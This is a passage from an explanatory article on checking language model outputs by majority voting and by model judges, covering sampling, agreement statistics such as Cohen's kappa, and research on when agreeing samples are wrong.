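# Majority voting and model judges for checking language model outputs: how reliable they are and whether their verdicts can be audited

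## The two methods and what it means to trust them

Majority voting and model judging are two ways to decide whether a language model's output is right or good. Chat assistants run on language models, which are programs that continue text. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is accepted. In model judging, a language model, usually a different one, grades the output. Both substitute for human checkers, who remain the usual standard but are slower and more expensive.

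Suppose a team has 10,000 answers from a model and can have people check only 300 of them. If the team picks the 300 at random and people find 80% of them correct, the share correct among all 10,000 is probably within about 4.5 percentage points of that figure. That is enough for some purposes, but it does not show which of the other 9,700 answers are wrong. A team that wants to throw out the bad answers, or to compare a dozen versions of the model every week, needs a verdict on every item and has to get most of them from a machine. The team can then also use the human labels as reference labels for testing the machine. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends that evaluators validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The Network is a group of nine countries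 and the European Union that writes guidance for testing AI systems.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the voting method under the name self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. A short program then counts the final answers, ignoring the reasoning, and returns the most common one. If 26 of 40 attempts at an arithmetic problem end in 18 and the rest are split among other numbers, it returns 18 with a vote share of 0.65. The method needs no human labels, extra training or second model. It assumes that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer even when they differ, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. To check an answer it already has, the team asks the model the question again many times and sees whether that answer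 matches the most common one.

The other method is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model), a name coined by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The judge model receives instructions, the question, and either one answer to grade or two to compare. Sometimes it also receives a correct solution. It returns a verdict, which may be a score, a label such as "correct", or a choice between the two answers, and it can add an explanation. The model whose outputs are judged is called the candidate.

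How well either method works depends on the kind of answer it checks. Some answers have one right value, such as a sum, a date or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Voting suits these because a program can tell when two answers match. A factual claim, such as that one drug interacts with another, is also true or false, but a model can word it in many ways, so someone or something has to decide which wordings agree before anyone can count votes. A judge model can check the claim as worded, either by comparing it with a source document or by relying on what it learned in training. Open-ended text, such as a summary, a letter or a piece of advice, has no single right answer, and competent people disagree about which of two versions is better. Wang and colleagues limited voting to questions with a fixed set of answers, but said it could extend to free text given a good measure of whether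 two texts agree. Zheng and colleagues proposed the model judge particularly for open-ended questions, for which they thought a rule-based checking program would be extremely hard to write.

### Prompts, sampling and temperature

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a model, including the question and any instructions or examples. The model generates its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. In sampling, the software picks at random, in proportion to those probabilities. An early pick can change all the reasoning that follows, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

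Temperature, written T, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and 2 changes them to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature falls towards zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1. At a setting of zero, the software always chooses that token, which is called greedy decoding, although outputs can still vary a little because of the way providers run their models.

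Voting needs a temperature above zero, since forty copies of the same greedy answer count as only one vote. For judge models, the usual preference is temperature zero. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI from the Stanford AIMS Lab, recommends this setting to remove sampling randomness from the verdict.

*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) points out a problem with that advice. Any one output is a single draw from the distribution of outputs the model could have produced. Suppose a judge model would call a certain answer correct in 70% of draws and incorrect in 30%. An engineer can get the same draw every time by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The verdict then looks reliable, but it may be one of the 30%, and repeating it doesn't show how often other draws would disagree.

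### Four questions about a verdict

People who ask whether they can trust a judge model may be asking whether its verdict is right, whether it would give the same verdict again, whether someone else could re-run it later, or whether someone could check the verdict from the records. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, and people often cite evidence about one as if it applied to another.

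Validity is how closely verdicts track what they are supposed to measure. For an arithmetic answer that is correctness, which is easy to define, but for a summary the target takes some work to define. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences that starts with a loose background concept ("a good summary"), followed by the exact definition a researcher adopts ("states the main findings and adds nothing false"), a scoring procedure (the judge model and its prompt), and the scores themselves. A score is valid when it reflects the researcher's definition. Human labels can also be invalid if the labellers had vague instructions or each understood the criterion differently, and agreement with those labels then proves less than it seems to.

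*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks validity into two testable conditions. The verdict should stay the same when an edit, such as a change of layout, doesn't affect the quality being measured. It should change when an edit does affect that quality, even if the edit is as small as one wrong digit in a dosage. A judge that approves every answer meets the first condition perfectly but fails the second.

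Repeatability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when asked again under the same conditions. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is consistent but wrong. A judge model that compares two answers and always picks the one it reads first has the same problem. It gives the same verdicts every time, even when someone else runs it with the same prompts. Yet if the order of the answers is random, it picks the better one only half the time. Repeating the same comparisons can't expose this fault, but swapping the two answers does, because the judge then picks the answer it had rejected. Complete records would also expose it, since they would show that the judge always picked the first answer.

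Poor repeatability, however, does limit validity. Suppose the verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect", and two runs disagree on 18% of the items. Exactly one run is wrong on each of those items, so the error rate averaged over the two runs must be at least 9%. It may be much higher, because both runs can be wrong on the remaining items. In the measurement terms that Chehbouni and colleagues use, repeating the procedure reveals random errors but not systematic ones, which recur each time.

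The total score can also stay the same between runs while individual verdicts change. If 100 verdicts flip from "correct" to "incorrect" and another 100 flip the other way, the total does not move. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, warns against treating a stable total as proof that individual verdicts are stable. A team that only reports the share of correct answers may be able to tolerate such flips, but a team that deletes answers based on individual verdicts cannot, because which answers it keeps then depends on the run.

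Whether someone else can re-run a verdict later depends more on access to the judge than on how it behaves. If a company uses a judge model over the internet, the provider can update or withdraw it. Verdicts that were correct and consistent from day to day may then be impossible to reproduce a year later. A team that keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) on its own disk avoids this problem, though that model's verdicts may be worse.

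The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, defines three terms in *Artifact Review and Badging*. A result is repeatable if the researchers who obtained it can obtain it again, reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if an independent group can obtain it with materials it builds from scratch. ACM used "reproducible" and "replicable" the other way round until 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, so "reproducible" in an older paper may mean what ACM now calls "replicable". It is safer to state who repeated the work and with whose materials.

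A verdict is auditable if an outsider can check it from what the team stored, without calling the judge model. Either auditing or re-running can be possible without the other. The run records published with *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) include the text of the judge's verdict on every candidate, and a script recomputes every score from them, so a reader can check the arithmetic without the researchers' help. The researchers did not publish their prompts or their judge's configuration. They name the public tool they used and its version, but anyone who wants fresh verdicts has to rebuild the set-up from the tool's documentation.

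*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes the opposite case. In its experiment, pairs of judge models debated which of two answers was better. The program saved each round's verdict but not the text the judges wrote, and it entered "A" whenever it could not read a verdict in a first-round reply. A first-round "A" in the saved file may therefore be a judge's choice or a failure to read one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can find out how often the program failed to read a verdict without running the experiment again. They lacked an audit record, meaning the stored inputs, settings, raw outputs and code behind a verdict.

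None of this is settled practice yet. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published draft guidance in January 2026. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

### Measuring agreement

Once the team has human labels and machine verdicts on the same items, it can compute the share on which they match, but this share overstates the judge's reliability whenever one label is common. If people find 80% of the answers correct, a judge that marks every answer correct without reading it also agrees with them on 80% of items.

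Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that such habits would produce by chance. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random, at their own usual rates. The denominator is the most that any rater could gain over chance, and the numerator is what this one did gain. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and it falls below 0 when two raters agree less often than chance would have them do.

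Take 200 of the answers that people checked, and suppose the counts come out like this:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Judge: incorrect | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge and the human each mark 80% of the answers "correct", and they agree on 170 out of 200, or 85%. By chance, both would mark 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the answers "correct" and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 "incorrect", so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53, which puts the judge a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The 85% figure sounds better because it includes the agreement expected by chance. The table shows that the judge accepted 15 of the 40 answers people rejected. The judge that always marks answers "correct" gets a kappa of 0.

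Kappa depends on how common each label is, so kappas from collections with different shares of correct answers are hard to compare. If the judge and the human had each said "correct" half the time and still agreed on 85% of items, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.70. Interpreting a kappa also requires knowing who the two raters are. A kappa between a judge and people is evidence about validity, while one between two runs of the same judge measures repeatability. The judge that always picks the first answer would score very well on repeatability.

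Often the aim is to rank several systems, and the judge's ranking is then compared with one made by people. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. If two rankings of five systems differ only in the order of two neighbours, tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Tau can be high even when many verdicts are wrong. If a judge accepts no wrong answers but rejects one in ten of every system's correct ones, every score falls by a tenth and the order stays the same.

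## Judging an answer by sampling many and taking a vote

Self-consistency voting takes only a few lines of code, but most of its steps involve a choice that can change the result.

### The procedure

The team first fixes the prompt, including an instruction on how to state the final answer so that a program can find it in the output. Wang and colleagues ended their worked examples with "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the models mostly copied this format. Every sample should use the same prompt, because changing the wording can change the model's probabilities.

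The model then answers N times at a temperature above zero. Wang and colleagues took 40 samples at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7. A higher temperature gives more varied answers but can make each one worse. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, put the same four-option questions to several models ten times at each of three temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 59% to 43%, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 80.5%. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided closed commercial models because a provider's system may store and reuse replies, which would make a model look more consistent than it is.

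Next, a program extracts the final answer from each sample and normalises it, converting different ways of writing the same answer into one form. Without this step, "1/2" and "0.5" count as two answers and split the vote. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, found an algebra problem on which four samples gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5. Both are correct, but their program counted them as different answers. However, in the three sets of maths outputs they studied, merging all the correct forms would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

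Failing to find an answer reduced the vote's accuracy far more. Maths models usually put their final answer in a box, and Gui and colleagues tried a simple program that read only the last boxed expression. It found no usable answer in 36.5% of one small model's outputs, and the vote's accuracy fell from 54.9% to 37.4%. Any program that groups answers must do so without using the reference label; otherwise it may merge correct answers more thoroughly than wrong ones, and the vote will be more accurate in testing than in use.

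The team also needs a rule for samples that contain no usable answer. It can leave them out of the vote or count them all as votes for a single wrong answer. The choice makes almost no difference when such samples are rare, but Gui and colleagues found a large difference with Vicuna-13B, an older open model that often failed to give a valid answer. On a task that asks which of two statements is sarcastic, the winning answer was right 68% of the time when invalid outputs were left out and 19% of the time when they counted as one wrong answer.

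The answer with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them, so "majority vote" is a loose name for what is often a plurality. Ties need a rule fixed in advance. Gui and colleagues choose at random among the tied answers, while the program used in *Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) picks the one that appeared first. Of the 4,857 votes on reasoning questions in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 5% ended in a tie, and picking one of the tied answers was right 41% of the time. With only two samples, voting has no advantage over a single answer, as *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) points out. The second answer either matches the first or creates a tie, which the rule breaks at random.

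Finally, the team reports the winner and its vote share. It should also report the runner-up's share, because 40% against 38% is a much weaker result than 40% against 10%. In *Reasoning Consensus*, accuracy was 50% when the winner led by less than 25 percentage points and 87% when the vote was unanimous. The size of the lead therefore helps predict whether the winning answer is correct, although about one in eight unanimous answers was wrong.

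The winning answer's vote share from a few samples is also too high on average, because the winner is whichever answer happened to come up most. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that this share tends to start above the probability of the model's most likely answer and settles at that probability as samples accumulate. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the average winning share is 0.76 with three samples and about 0.61 with 40.

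### The original results

Wang and colleagues compared the vote with a single greedy answer in 2022, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The same model improved from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions. The weakest model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

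Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its output did not improve accuracy on GSM8K. The best version scored 74.1%, slightly below the plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

Voting has less room to improve newer models' accuracy on the same problems. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) found that a vote among ten samples raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 95.9% to 96.9%.

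### Why voting helps, and when it hurts

The argument for voting goes back to the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, and each is independently right with probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. Adding voters drives the majority's accuracy toward zero if p is below one half.

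A majority of nine votes is correct when at least five are, which happens 73% of the time if each vote has a 60% chance of being correct. This rises to 85% with 25 votes and about 98% with 101. If each vote has a 40% chance of being correct, a majority of nine is correct only 27% of the time, so a single answer would be the better choice. *Odds Law* (2026) treats a 50% chance as the point at which voting switches from amplifying correct answers to amplifying errors.

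Independence is a reasonable assumption when one model answers one prompt repeatedly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compared five sessions in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 maths problems 256 times. The share of correct answers to a given problem barely changed from session to session beyond what chance would produce. (Different judge models voting on the same item tend to share errors, which is a separate problem.)

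But the theorem applies to each question separately, not to a model's average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on two-option questions. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over nine answers raises its accuracy to 73%. If it always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, voting leaves its accuracy at 60%.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so a correct answer can win with far less than half the votes. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven wrong ones 10% each, the right answer wins once there are enough samples. If the model still gives the right answer 30% of the time but gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer loses. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives an upper bound of e^(−N(√0.45 − √0.30)²) on the right answer's chance of winning N votes. For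 200 samples this is below 5%, so voting is less accurate here than taking a single sample, which is right 30% of the time.

Bay and Yearick prove that as samples accumulate, the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The vote's accuracy over a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most likely answer is correct. On the 500 maths problems, this share was 45%, although the correct answer made up more than half the samples on only 20% of the problems. On the other problems that the vote got right, the correct answer won because the wrong samples were split among different answers. However, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on most of 198 hard science questions for two small models.

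Gui and colleagues show that the accuracy of a vote depends heavily on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. They take 20 stored answers, of which eight are correct and identical, and draw nine at random for a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. These cases look identical in a log that only marks each sample as right or wrong, so a team that wants to know how well voting works has to store the answers themselves.

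### How many samples a vote needs

The number of samples needed depends mainly on the gap, γ, between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. With N samples, the most likely answer leads the second by Nγ votes on average, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of N. The lead is much larger than this variation once N is well above 1/γ², so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of samples needed.

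*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee. If the model can produce m different answers, the most likely one wins with probability at least

1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Nγ²/2)

For the right answer at 30% and seven wrong ones at 10%, m is 8 and γ is 0.2, so 250 samples are enough for a 95% chance that the right answer wins. The formula is cautious. When there are only two answers, the number actually needed for a 95% chance is less than half of what it requires:

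| Probabilities of the two answers | Gap | Samples by the formula | Samples actually needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.40 | 38 | 15 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 150 | 65 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.10 | 600 | 270 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.02 | 15,000 | 6,800 |

These figures are for finding the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. For a question in the last row, thousands of samples would show which of two almost equally likely answers the model slightly favours, which is rarely worth the computation.

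In practice, most of the benefit comes from the first samples. Gui and colleagues found that increasing the number of votes from 9 to 17 raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 fields. In Bay and Yearick's data, the result of the vote changed little after 64 samples.

The team doesn't know the gap beforehand but can estimate it as the answers come in. Adaptive Consistency, a method from 2023, draws answers one at a time and stops when there is an estimated 95% probability that the current leader is the model's most likely answer. Park and colleagues simulated the method on stored samples from six reasoning models. Compared with always taking 32 samples, it used 45% less attention computation (the part that grows fastest with text length) on hard maths problems and 66% less on easier ones, with no loss of accuracy.

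### Claims and free text

Most methods that extend voting to free text use a model to decide which answers agree, so the model's mistakes affect the vote.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduces a method for checking a passage sentence by sentence. After writing the passage, the model writes 20 more from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. If the model has learned a fact, most of the new passages should agree on it, whereas invented details should vary. In the simplest of the method's five versions, a language model reads each new passage and answers yes or no to whether it supports the sentence. A "yes" scores 0, a "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. If 12 of the 20 passages support the claim that someone studied at Oxford and 8 don't, the score is 0.4.

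In this version, a passage counts as agreeing with a sentence only if it supports the sentence, and the model that answers the yes-or-no question decides whether it does. A passage that never mentions the person's education therefore counts against the claim as much as one that names another university. Another version uses a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions, and compares how strongly each passage contradicts the sentence with how strongly it implies it. Of the remaining three, one compares wording, one counts word sequences, and one generates multiple-choice questions from the original passage and checks whether the new passages lead to the same answers.

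Manakul and colleagues tested these on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, including biographies. People had labelled all 1,908 sentences. The method found false sentences better than scores based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. However, 73% of the sentences contained an error, so flagging sentences at random would have been right about 73% of the time. On more accurate text, a larger share of the sentences the method flags would probably be true.

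A sentence can also contain several facts, only one of which is wrong. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore splits text into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw", and checks each one. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a check that needs less computation. It scores a response by how common its words, or very similar ones, are across the samples. Two words match if their similarity passes a fixed threshold.

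Semantic entropy groups whole answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and put two in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true the other must be too. A language model or a smaller model trained for the task decides this. In the version that needs only the text of the answers, the method then computes

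H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms, H is 0 if all ten answers mean the same, about 0.80 if they split seven, two and one, and 2.30 if all ten differ. A high value suggests that the model is making up its answer. Unlike the vote share, H takes every group into account, not only the largest.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy by measuring how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance would give 50%. Semantic entropy averaged 79% over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 69% for a similar measure that treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Semantic entropy can't detect errors that the model makes consistently.

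The grouping rule can also be too strict for the question. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The method groups two answers only if each entails the other, and the year doesn't entail the full date, so it separated them and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

For longer text, the method breaks a passage into claims, has a model write questions that each claim answers, and samples new answers to those questions. This avoids the problem that resampled whole passages may cover different facts without disagreeing about any.

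A third approach, Universal Self-Consistency, puts all the responses into one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one, so nobody has to define what counts as agreement. Oh and Lee checked how often the chosen response belonged to the largest group of agreeing responses among ten. Across seven tasks, Llama-3.1-8B picked from that group 79% of the time, compared with 75% for a random pick, and Llama-3.3-70B did so 90% of the time, compared with 86%. A random pick does well because most of the ten responses usually agree. On questions with short answers, the smaller model's choices were right 67.7% of the time, while the most common answer was right 72.2% of the time. For the larger model, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

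Oh and Lee propose comparing responses by numerical summaries that the model learns to produce, which raised the smaller model's figure from 79% to 93%. For the long responses, though, they used another language model, GPT-4.1, to identify the largest group, so that result also depends partly on a judge model.

### Correct answers that the vote misses

Often the correct answer is among the samples but doesn't win. Researchers measure this by comparing the vote with an "oracle", an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever there is one. No real system can do this without already knowing the answer. The table gives results from Park and colleagues (first two rows) and Bay and Yearick (last two), as percentages of questions:

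| Questions | Models | Samples | Single answer right | Vote right | Correct answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (hard competition maths) | Six reasoning models | 32 | 60.7 | 75.0 | 83.1 |
| AMC 2023 and MATH-500 (easier maths) | The same six | 32 | 93.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27 | 45 | 88 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77 | 87 | 100 |

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the comparison to separate two kinds of failure. In the first row, the vote chose a wrong answer on 8.1% of the problems even though at least one sample was correct. On another 16.9%, no sample was correct. Better selection could help only with the 8.1%.

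The gap varies a lot between models. On the 2024 AIME problems, the smallest of the six models had a correct answer among its samples 80% of the time, but its vote was right only 57% of the time. For Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, both figures were 93.3%, so the vote was right whenever any sample was.

More samples widen the gap between how often a correct answer appears and how often the vote picks it, because each sample is another chance to produce the correct answer while the vote's accuracy levels off. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), going from 16 to 32 samples on TriviaQA raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 86.0% to 87.9%, but the vote's accuracy only from 76.8% to 77.1%. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options would almost certainly produce the right letter at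 least once in 32 tries, and no selector could recognise it as more than a guess. Lucky guesses matter less on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer narrowly lost the vote. Asked 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*, Llama-3.1-8B answered "stephen king" 47 times and "dean koontz", the correct answer, 42 times. It also answered "steven king" once, which the program counted separately, but merging the two spellings would only have given the wrong answer another vote.

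Marina and colleagues trained a small program to rank the answers by features such as how often each occurred, how close it was in meaning to the others, and how coherent its reasoning was. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things, the program did better with 18 samples than the plain vote did with 99. On maths problems it was only about as good as other methods. Unlike plain voting, it needs training on questions with known answers.

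## When the samples agree and are wrong

A high vote share doesn't prove that an answer is right, but a team without reference labels may treat it as proof. Some systems already rely on vote share, for example by accepting an answer when most samples agree and passing the question to a larger model when they don't.

A sampled answer can be wrong by accident, as when the model drops a minus sign on one attempt in ten. It can also repeat an error the model learned in training, such as a false date that appears on many web pages. Voting removes most accidental errors, since they rarely lead to the same wrong answer twice, but it doesn't remove the false date, because every sample comes from the same trained network.

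The samples can still be independent in the sense of the previous section, but they all come from the same probability distribution. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions nearly the same way every time, and its usual answer is right for 80 of them. A near-unanimous vote from this model is right about 80% of the time, whether the team takes 10 samples or 1,000. More samples give a more precise estimate of the vote share, but the team needs labels to find out that the accuracy is 80%.

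### How well vote share predicts correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tests on a large scale whether vote share indicates correctness. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. This produced 5,300 votes of 50 samples each, or 265,000 samples in total.

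Ding used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when there is no relationship, to measure how closely vote share tracked whether the vote was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Ding calls this weak, although even a perfect signal would usually score below 1, because each vote is either right or wrong. If half the votes are right and no two vote shares are equal, the maximum is about 0.87. The correlations were mostly higher on AIME than on GPQA, where none exceeded 0.38.

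The GPQA results show what this means for a team that accepts any answer with a vote share of at least 0.8:

| Model | All votes: wrong | Votes with a share of 0.8 or more | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48–49% | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's samples agreed most often, but its votes were slightly less accurate than mini's. Keeping only its high-agreement answers would have cut the error rate from 52% to 48%. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same rule would have cut it from 42% to 28%. Ding suggests that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant may concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, but did not test this.

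Many of the errors recurred when other people ran the same questions with their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who ran the question, typically two or three people. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of them, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Shuffling the options between samples would make such a bias show up as disagreement.

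Ding acknowledges some weaknesses in the study. Nobody recorded which versions of the models the participants used, some of the GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or mislabelled, and the gpt-4.1 models are not reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In a smaller rerun with dated snapshots, gpt-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did and were no more accurate. Ding also took ten samples from each of three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a vote share of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

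### Why wrong answers agree

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to test whether a preference for one wrong answer could fully explain the agreement. For each vote that went wrong, they used other votes on the same question to estimate how often the model picked each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples with those probabilities. The simulated samples reproduced 81–93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Differences between the participants' prompts may explain the shortfall on AIME. When the team tested five open models with a single prompt, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

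So a tendency toward one wrong answer can be enough to make the samples agree, even if nothing unusual links them. The decomposition does not show what causes this tendency.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors in which a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. It reports that these errors stay as common or become more common as models grow, and that four types of error detector perform poorly on them.

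Reasoning before answering also makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be on or off with the same weights. This rules out differences in training as an explanation. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five sets eight times in each mode. For a question with n wrong samples, of which n_a give the wrong answer a, Althoubi computed

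C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. C is the probability that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer. If four of six wrong samples agree and the other two each give something different, C is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4.

Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500 and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so C may have risen because the model was getting a different set of questions wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that had at least two wrong samples in both modes. C was higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

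This did not make voting less useful overall. With reasoning on, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%, so the pattern of wrong answers could decide the vote on far fewer questions. On MATH-500, using eight samples instead of one removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. When fewer than half the samples were correct, voting still gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but Althoubi had too few such questions to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

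### Weighting votes by confidence

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples that seem more reliable, using signals such as token probabilities, the length of the reasoning and how often the model hedged. Across eight models and five question sets, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

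*When Self-Consistency Backfires* helps explain this for token probabilities. It measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B favoured the option letter it was writing over the next most likely letter. Even in samples whose answer differed from the winning one, the odds for the chosen letter were typically more than 700 million to one. The model's reasoning has probably settled the answer by the time it writes the letter, so the probability is weak evidence of whether that reasoning was sound. The model was slightly more confident in correct samples than in incorrect ones across different questions, but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which are the ones a vote has to choose between.

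*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a small gain from weighting votes by the confidence a model was trained to state. On TriviaQA with 16 samples, this raised accuracy from 78.6% to 79.1%. Taking the single most confident answer instead lowered it to 77.8%.

### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* compares a vote among 64 samples with a single sample on each of the 198 GPQA questions. The vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

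Both results can hold because the losses were more common but the largest gains were bigger. If a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and a particular wrong one 60% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy on that question by 10 percentage points. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones, voting can raise its accuracy by 60 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70. A team that cares only about its total score should therefore look at the average rather than the number of questions that got worse.

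The vote share was a poor guide to which answers to trust:

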